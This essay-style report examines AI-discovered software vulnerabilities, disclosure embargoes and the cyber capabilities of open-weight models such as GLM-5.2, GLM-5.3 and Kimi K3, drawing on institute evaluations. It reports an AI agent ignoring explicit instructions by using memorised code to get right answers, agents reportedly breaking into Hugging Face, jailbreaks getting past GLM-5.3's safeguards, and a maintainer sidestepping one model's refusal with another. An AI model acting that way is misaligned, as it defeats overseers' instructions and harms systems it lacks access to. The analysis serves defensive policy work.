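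Small projects have the same problem without Microsoft's staff. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the maintainer of the file-copying tool rclone, who received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in one month this summer. About three quarters of them contained something that needed attention. In October the maintainer of radare2, a tool for taking programs apart, asked Anthropic's free scanning service to check the code. According to *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026), 372 reports arrived at one in the morning, and none were false alarms. The project is one person's hobby, and its policy is to fix and publish every known flaw within 24 hours.

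Arora and colleagues studied vendors that could respond to pressure by working faster. Publicity can do much less to speed up a volunteer who is already working through 372 reports, and it would reveal all the unfixed flaws to attackers.

### A rumour is enough

Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor and a core maintainer of the programming language OCaml, described an especially fast case on 22 August 2026. The week before, he had received a private report through the trading firm Jane Street about a flaw in cohttp, which OCaml programmers use to build web servers. Somebody had found the flaw with Anthropic's model Claude Fable.

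Before studying the proposed fix closely, Madhavapeddy asked his own AI agent to look for similar problems in the affected code. Claude Fable refused because of its security restrictions, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, found several related flaws. His agent then took less than a minute to write a working exploit for a test server on his own machine. After discussing possible fixes with the person who had reported the flaw, he posted one publicly so that other developers could review it, which normally takes a few days. About ten minutes after he posted it, his website began to receive requests that matched the flaw.

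Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, relayed the case as evidence that an AI agent can find an exploit from a rumour. But the case contains two different events, and the requests followed a public fix, which reveals much more than a rumour. The requests suggest that somebody monitors public code automatically and reacts within minutes. However, the flaw was of a common type that automated scanners test websites for all the time. Without knowing how many similar requests arrived on an ordinary day, one can't be sure that the fix prompted these. Madhavapeddy does not report that any of them succeeded.

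The evidence about rumours comes from Madhavapeddy's own agent, which needed only the name of the program and a rough idea of the problem to find the flaw. He knew there was something to find, while an outsider who hears a rumour can only suspect it. But an outsider can try with very little effort, and Chainguard found one of the PHP flaws from an even vaguer hint.

In a 2024 experiment that Madhavapeddy also cites, Fang and colleagues tested how much a public description of a flaw helps an AI agent exploit it. Their GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of 15 known flaws (87%) when it had the descriptions and one (7%) when it didn't. GPT-4 was weak at hacking by today's standards, and 15 flaws is a small sample. Newer models find many flaws without any description, so they depend less on hints, but a hint still helps an attacker choose which programs to search first.

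### How long a secret lasts

An embargo protects users only until somebody else finds the flaw. If outsiders have the same chance, r, of finding it each day, the chance that they miss it on one day is 1 − r, and the chance that it stays private for D days is (1 − r)^D. The table uses three invented daily rates to show the chance that somebody finds the flaw before the embargo ends.

| Invented daily chance of rediscovery | 14 days | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |
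|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| 0.5% | 7% | 14% | 26% | 36% |
| 2% | 25% | 45% | 70% | 84% |

At 0.1% a day, a 90-day embargo usually works. At 2%, it usually fails, while a 30-day embargo succeeds slightly more often than not.

The rate at which other people find the same flaw used to be very low. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* examined a private collection of zero-day flaws and exploits, and estimated that about 5.7% of such flaws become known to others within a year. This corresponds to about a 1.4% chance over 90 days. The collection's owners had presumably kept flaws that were hard to find, so the rate for ordinary flaws was probably higher. It must be far higher now for some targets, since three teams reported the same PHP problem within two weeks.

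There is probably no single rate in 2026. In April, the maintainer Jeremy Stanley asked other open-source developers whether they should treat every flaw found with AI as easy for others to find, and stop using embargoes. Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that the answer depends on how somebody found the flaw. Anyone can repeat a search that a small model did on a home computer, but few people can repeat one for which Anthropic paid tens of thousands of dollars. The rate can also jump during an embargo, when a better model comes out or somebody reveals a hint. The formula assumes a constant rate, so it doesn't account for these jumps.

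A high rate favours shorter embargoes for two reasons. A short embargo is more likely to hold, and if it fails, the outsider has less time to use the flaw before the public hears of it. The average number of days on which an outsider knows about the flaw and the public doesn't is

D − (1 − r)(1 − (1 − r)^D) / r,

counting the day of discovery. At 2% a day, this comes to about 49 days for a 90-day embargo and about eight days for a 30-day one. Making the embargo a third as long reduces the hidden exposure to about a sixth. Project Zero and Anthropic gave faster rediscovery as a reason for their new 30-day deadlines.

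Publishing a flaw immediately is better than waiting for a patch only if users can protect themselves without one, for instance by switching off the affected service, or if attackers almost certainly know about the flaw already. Suppose the vendor needs 30 days to write a patch. If the finder publishes at once, attackers know about the flaw for all 30 days. If the finder waits, there is a 55% chance, even at the 2% daily rate, that no outsider finds it before the patch, and anyone who does may be another honest researcher. At a hypothetical rate of 50% a day, the flaw would have less than a 1% chance of staying secret for a week, and an embargo would mainly keep defenders uninformed.

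The arithmetic therefore supports publishing soon after a fix is ready and getting the fix ready sooner. It is less clear what to do when a deadline passes without a fix. Dahlman warns that dropping an embargo doesn't reduce the work of fixing flaws and may slow fixes down, because maintainers have to interrupt other work. Arora's results suggest that pressure did work on vendors that were putting off repairs. A sensible deadline would depend on whether a company is ignoring the report or a volunteer is working on it, although Project Zero has good reasons for not wanting to argue with every vendor about which is the case.

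### What carries over to AI results

An AI test score is much less specific than a flaw report. Wang and colleagues' results for GPT-5.5, for example, did not reveal a new weakness in anyone's software. By contrast, the attackers who used the BeyondTrust flaw within four days knew which product to attack. The surge in attacks that Bilge and Dumitras measured is therefore a poor guide to what follows a published score.

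However, reports on a model's hacking ability often contain more than a score. Suppose a developer writes that its model found a serious flaw in a particular email program and that no patch exists yet. Before 2026, this would have been fairly safe to publish. Now it may be enough for somebody with a good model to find the same flaw. According to an account of the PHP leak that Willison quotes, even a video from Calif that showed the attack working but revealed few details sped up other people's work on exploits.

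Testers should therefore be careful with details that seem harmless, such as the name of a program, the faulty part or the general type of flaw. Even the label next to a hash can help attackers. Anthropic labelled one of its hashes as concerning a program for running virtual computers. Only a few such programs are in wide use, so the label narrowed the search a little, although attackers would probably search these programs anyway. Leaving out such labels until a patch is available would not weaken the score.

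Elicitation recipes are closer to published attack tools. If Litvak's finding carries over, attackers will quickly adopt a short prompt that works on a public model and mostly ignore a recipe that needs expensive further training. But a short prompt is also easier to guess, so publishing it may help attackers less than its popularity would suggest. Publishing a recipe for cheap further training of an open-weight model may help them most, because many people could follow it who would not have thought of it themselves.

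Ransbotham and Mitra found that attacks that started sooner also ended sooner, apparently because defenders responded. This is their most reassuring result, but also the hardest to apply to AI. If nobody has a countermeasure, as is often the case in biology, publication may make misuse start sooner without making it end sooner.

The rediscovery formula assumes a constant daily chance of rediscovery, so it also needs a change before anyone uses it for capabilities. Other developers' chance of building a model as capable as Mythos Preview is close to zero at first and rises as they catch up, which Cheng and colleagues expected to take 6 to 12 months. A secret about a capability is therefore safer in the first few months than the formula predicts, but it is probably worth very little by the time other developers catch up.

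### Measuring misuse after an evaluation

No study yet seems to have measured misuse following the publication of a capability evaluation. AI companies report cases in which criminals used their models, but these reports don't show whether a published test led anyone to try. Both sides therefore rely on analogies with software and arguments about what criminals would probably do.

Researchers could borrow Ransbotham and Mitra's design, replacing intrusion alerts with records of misuse, such as the requests that a developer's filters block and the accounts it bans. They would compare the kind of misuse that a report describes with a similar kind that it doesn't mention, on the same model, before and after publication. Suppose a report describes a model's skill at writing exploits for web servers, and blocked requests for such exploits then rise from 200 to 300 a week, while blocked requests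 about phone apps rise from 180 to 225. The second group grew by 25%. At that rate, the first group would have reached about 250 without the report, so the estimated effect of publication is 50 more blocked requests a week.

Timing is the main difficulty, because developers usually publish their test results on the day they release a model, and misuse of a new model would rise even if they published nothing. The study should use tests that outsiders run on models that have been public for months. An institute such as AISI could go further and choose publication dates at random. If it had 40 finished reports that contained no sensitive details, it could publish a random 20 immediately and the rest after 60 days. It could also publish only the headline result in some cases and the full method in others, to learn which of the two affects misuse.

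The researchers would also have to measure the benefits of publication, because a study of harms alone could only count against it. They could record how soon the developer strengthened its filters, whether companies installed patches sooner, and whether other testers found mistakes in the method.

Even a good study would miss a lot, including what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. Some of the extra blocked requests would come from students and journalists who had read about the test, so someone would have to check a sample by hand. Developers own the records and have an interest in the answer, which is a reason to let an independent institute analyse the records. Biological attacks are so rare that no study could measure a change in how often they happen. Researchers could count attempts to get dangerous laboratory advice, but they would still have to guess how many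 of the people asking could have used it.

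## Can anything be repaired once a model's weights are public?

A warning is more useful when somebody can act on it. Google can remove a malicious app from its store and, as it did with DroidDream, from people's phones. It may miss some phones, but each removal leaves fewer working copies of the malware.

The developer of a closed model has more control than Google, because every request passes through servers that the developer or its partners run. The developer can update the safeguards for everyone or switch the model off. When the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5, users had no copies of their own to run.

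Downloaded weights work without contacting the developer. If Z.ai, the Beijing company that makes the GLM models, deleted its flagship GLM-5.3 from the download site Hugging Face, anyone who had kept a copy could put it back online. Z.ai's model card there, *GLM-5.3*, has shown 410,074 downloads in a month, though many were probably automatic or repeated. It has also listed 37 compressed copies and three versions that people had trained further.

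### Which safeguards disappear

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible. Most of the safeguards on a closed model depend on the developer controlling access to it:

| Safeguard | Closed model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can look for signs of misuse | The developer can't see what people do on their own machines |
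| Filters on requests and answers | The developer runs and updates them | Whoever runs the model decides whether to have any |
| Account bans | They work until the user opens another account | There is no account to ban |
| Refusal training | It stays in the model, though jailbreaks may get round it | It comes with the weights, but users can often remove it |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | Existing copies keep working |

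A few of these safeguards survive because many people use open-weight models through Z.ai or a hosting company, which can filter requests and ban customers. GLM-5.3's 753 billion parameters take up about 750 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, far more than a home computer has. A criminal who wants privacy therefore has to rent or steal a powerful server, or make do with a compressed copy. This will put off some amateurs, but probably not an organised gang.

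Defenders can't repair the model, but they can repair the software it would attack and use the same model to look for flaws in that software. That makes an irreversible release less serious for cyberattacks than for biology.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2, its previous flagship, on 16 June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded them and ran the model on its own servers. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model achieved 21.4% of the possible capabilities on ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley's test based on flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. With external filters off, Opus 4.8 achieved 38.1% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of 285 difficult hacking puzzles, while GPT-5.5 solved 70.5%. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it came out,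 about level with Opus 4.6 from February.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, but it refused none of ten exploit-development tasks. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct, so the results don't show that the answers would have helped anyone. CAISI published the totals and kept both sets of questions private. It calls its refusal results a lower bound on misuse, since people who run the model themselves can remove the refusals.

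AISI found GLM-5.2 similarly capable. GLM-5.2 got to step 11 on average in the simulated 32-step attack that Mythos Preview had finished three times in ten. A full-length attempt cost an estimated $46 at Z.ai's advertised prices, compared with roughly $85 for the Claude models closest to it in capability. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, was less capable but cost only $1.19 per attempt. At low prices, an attacker can afford to try again after each failure.

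The tests of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, were more reassuring. Moonshot launched the model as an online service on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, but it never ran code of the attacker's choosing on any of the 41 flaws, while the best models did so on 20 on average. In the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5.

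The model finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes inferred that it could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only some of their usual tests, so their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone and is quite uncertain.

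*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article from late August, cited the Kimi K3 result as a sign that alarm about open models might exceed the threat. That was a fair reading of Kimi K3, but a reassuring result applies only to the model tested. Z.ai announced a much stronger model three weeks after the Kimi K3 assessment appeared.

### Two weeks' notice

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It had started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and trained it further, partly on hacking exercises in controlled environments. Z.ai wrote that the cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". These are some of the scores it published:

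| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (known flaws in open-source software) | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| ExploitGym (working exploits for 869 flaws, six-hour limit) | 39 | 70 | 130 | 293 |
| ExploitBench (share of capabilities achieved) | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 76.5% |

The CyberGym score attracted headlines because it was higher than the American models' scores, but the other two rows are more informative about danger. In ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 built more than three times as many exploits as its predecessor, but fewer than half as many as GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai's ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 agree with those in the two institutes' joint assessment. Z.ai may have copied those scores, but if it didn't, the agreement is good evidence that its testing was sound.

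Z.ai had also run GLM-5.3 on real software, and said the model had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old. Z.ai keeps a public ledger of its findings, which noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reviewed on 18 August. The critical and high categories together contain 1,097 vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) correctly reported over 1,000 critical and high ones, while SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) understated their seriousness by describing the 1,097 as "medium-to-high severity".

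The number of real flaws is less certain. As noze points out, CyberGym reports 759 crashes from AI-written tests, and checking them by hand confirmed nine new flaws. Z.ai's findings may have been checked more thoroughly than those crashes, but a count of findings doesn't show whether they were.

A test by the code-scanning company Semgrep is also less alarming. *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 23.8% at finding flaws, slightly below GLM-5.2's 26.8%. The score combines the share of flaws a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct. About 82% of GLM-5.3's reports were correct, but it found only around 14% of the flaws. The further training seems to have helped it much more with exploiting a known flaw than with finding unknown ones.

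Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. KrASIA reports that Z.ai reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for these partners and for verified users. Z.ai could enforce this limit only on its own service, not on weights that anyone can download. It also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

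The two-week delay resembled an embargo, but it was very short for the work involved. On 18 August the ledger listed 53 findings as disclosed and 2,383 as still under embargo. Z.ai weakened that embargo by releasing the weights of the model that had found the flaws, because anyone could then run it on the same projects and find many of them again. Anthropic had a similar backlog in April, but it kept Mythos Preview restricted while maintainers worked through the reports. Baptista and Chen note that Anthropic still offers Mythos Preview's stronger successor, Mythos 5, only to vetted organisations.

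OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on 17 August by warning that open-weight models with cyber skills close to those of the best models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, and OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier, but neither fact makes the warning wrong.

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it hadn't said what licence the weights would have, and the description on the model card names none. GLM-5.2 and a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, have the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. Honest companies need to know the terms before they build on GLM-5.3. The licence hardly matters for security, because it won't stop someone prepared to break into a hospital's network.

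### What outside testers found

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic followed on 29 September with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which reports that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is good at building complete exploits without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against Claude models with safeguards on. The paper concludes that the release significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, and that defenders can benefit from the model too.

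Anthropic sells competing models and has argued for restricting models like GLM-5.2, so the comparison serves its interests. Its conclusion about the safeguards is still plausible, since CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 refused no exploit-development tasks. The exact percentages matter less than they would for a closed model, because Z.ai can't fix the copies people already have.

In late October the security company Irregular published a test closer to a real break-in. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route into a simulated network, carry out several dependent steps and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, which is a lenient standard because one lucky success counts the same as succeeding every time. Irregular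 called this its strongest result for an open-weight model, but GLM-5.3 still trails the leading closed models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Transcript reviewers found that the model had drawn on its memory of the original code in about 80% of the successful runs they examined. Someone who remembers the original can spot a planted change without understanding why it is dangerous. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this. The model repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when Irregular explicitly told it not to, and used that code to get the right answer. Irregular had seen closed models use memorised code as well, so the problem affects published scores for finding flaws generally. Defenders should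 expect worse results on private or newly written software than those scores suggest.

Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That agrees with Z.ai's own claim. The institute released a short note and a detailed report.

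Testers with very different interests broadly agree that GLM-5.3 builds exploits much better than any earlier open-weight model, but not as well as the best closed models. They also agree that there is little to stop someone from misusing it.

### How long defenders have

Closed models have so far gained dangerous cyber abilities first, and open models have caught up some months later. During those months, defenders can use the closed model, or at least read about it, while most attackers have no equally capable model they can run without safeguards. AISI describes this lag as preparation time.

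AISI measured the lag between open and closed models by finding earlier closed models that performed about as well as a new open one. On 70 short exercises, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. In the simulated networks, where the model has to carry out a long attack without help, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. These results put the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten that AISI had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than exercises.

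Epoch AI later estimated that GLM-5.3 trailed the best closed models by six to seven months. Its *Open-weight models* explains that this estimate, published on 16 October, uses a single index of cyber ability and is based on when the best closed model reached GLM-5.3's score.

Epoch AI's index and the institutes' tests measure the lag differently, so comparing their results doesn't show that it has stopped shrinking or grown. Six or seven months before GLM-5.3's announcement was January or February 2026, and Opus 4.6 came out in February, so a lag of that length would put the two models about level. But AISI's short exercises and CAISI's combined cyber score had already put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, and GLM-5.3 is clearly better than GLM-5.2 at exploits. Epoch AI's index therefore probably rates open models lower than the institutes' tests do.

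Other estimates differ because they measure different things. Epoch AI found in May that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January, but it measured general ability, including subjects like mathematics. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind on its own measure of general ability, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. A study summarised by the website 4o4-ai estimated how long each hacking task takes a human expert and placed GLM-5, an older model, 5.7 months behind.

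Errors in the tests may also bias the estimated lag in either direction. AISI may have slightly overstated the lag because it made no special effort to get the best out of the open models. But open models may do better on public tests than on new ones, which would make the lag look smaller than it is. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks but significantly weaker on a private programming test that GLM-5.2 couldn't have seen in training. All these figures describe the lag on the day an open model is released. If closed models keep improving, the lag then grows until the next open release.

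AISI warned in July that its figures were not a prediction of whether open models would soon match Mythos Preview, which was an unusually big jump in ability. The evidence from GLM-5.3 is mixed. Z.ai measured its score on ExploitBench at 54.4%, close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only four months earlier. However, Z.ai and CAISI ran the test differently, and Epoch AI's index would place GLM-5.3 before Mythos Preview. In May, Anthropic's researchers had expected models of Mythos Preview's level to become widely available in November at the earliest. GLM-5.3 may have come close to that level at building exploits in August.

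### What happened in the meantime

Preparation time helps only if people use it. By 2 November, almost seven months after it announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about 12%. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because maintainers don't always tell Anthropic about a fix. Many of the reports were also presumably recent, which left maintainers less time to fix the flaws. But seven months is the top of AISI's range, and most of the reported flaws still had no known patch.

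A patch can even help attackers until users receive it. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already in Firefox's public code, but users had not yet received them. A victim would only have needed to click once. This test is worth publishing after the model's release because Firefox's developers can act on it by shortening the time between a public fix and the update.

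Lawfare argues that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should put more effort into securing their own and private companies' systems. The slow patching is a reason to put more effort into security, but also to value any delay in a model's release, since defenders still have so much to patch. AISI thinks no current method makes an open release safe, but that several together could meaningfully reduce the risk.

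A hospital that read AISI's report on Mythos Preview in April could have assumed that a similar model would be freely available within a year or so, and planned to replace its oldest systems sooner. It could not have learned this from malware analysis, which describes attacks that have already begun.

### Who learns from a test of a released model?

The tests that CAISI, Anthropic and others published after GLM-5.3's release resemble malware reports in that attackers already had the model. The tests did inform defenders. For instance, a company that had planned to let GLM-5.3 work unsupervised on its systems learned from Irregular's test that the model may ignore instructions. But the tests may also have helped criminals choose among free models.

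The order of events suggests that the published tests gave criminals little guidance. Z.ai had advertised the model's cyber scores alongside its competitors' a month before CAISI's assessment, so anyone choosing a model for hacking already had most of the information they needed on 14 August. They could learn something more from Anthropic's failure rates, but a criminal with the weights would soon have noticed how rarely the model refused.

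Tests of GLM-5.2 are more likely to have guided criminals. Z.ai had published no cyber scores for the model, so outsiders supplied nearly all the evidence of its cyber abilities. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported on 25 June that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how to misuse the model. CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July and released it nine days later, so it can't have started the interest, and neither can AISI's. But two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had published favourable tests by 25 June, and the hackers may have read them. They may also have noticed that the model was new, free and good at programming.

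Axios also reported at GLM-5.3's launch that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an attack on Taiwan's government. The attack came before anyone could download GLM-5.3, so it isn't evidence about the later tests. Nobody seems to have traced a real attack to a published evaluation of either GLM model. That is only mildly reassuring, since an attacker who runs a model privately leaves its developer no record to search. This privacy is Saxe's main worry in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, and Saxe predicts there that criminals will manage teams of hacking agents through the stages of a break-in.

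In one clear case of defensive use, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that has criticised the safety of GLM-5.2, calls this overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

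Both have a point, but they are talking about different defenders. Hugging Face employs people who can start using a new model during an emergency. A hospital depends on suppliers for patches, and the backlog of unfixed flaws suggests it may wait a long time. A warning about GLM-5.3 helps the hospital only if it includes something its staff can do, such as a list of systems to update or disconnect first, which they couldn't get from the model's scores.

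Testing a model before its weights are released could achieve more, because the developer can still postpone the release or change the model. Government testers published their Kimi K3 assessment four days before the planned release, which shows that they can publish in time but left the developer little time to reconsider. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of new models offers such testers limited help, because it reportedly covers only certain closed models, whose developers could still fix their safeguards after release.
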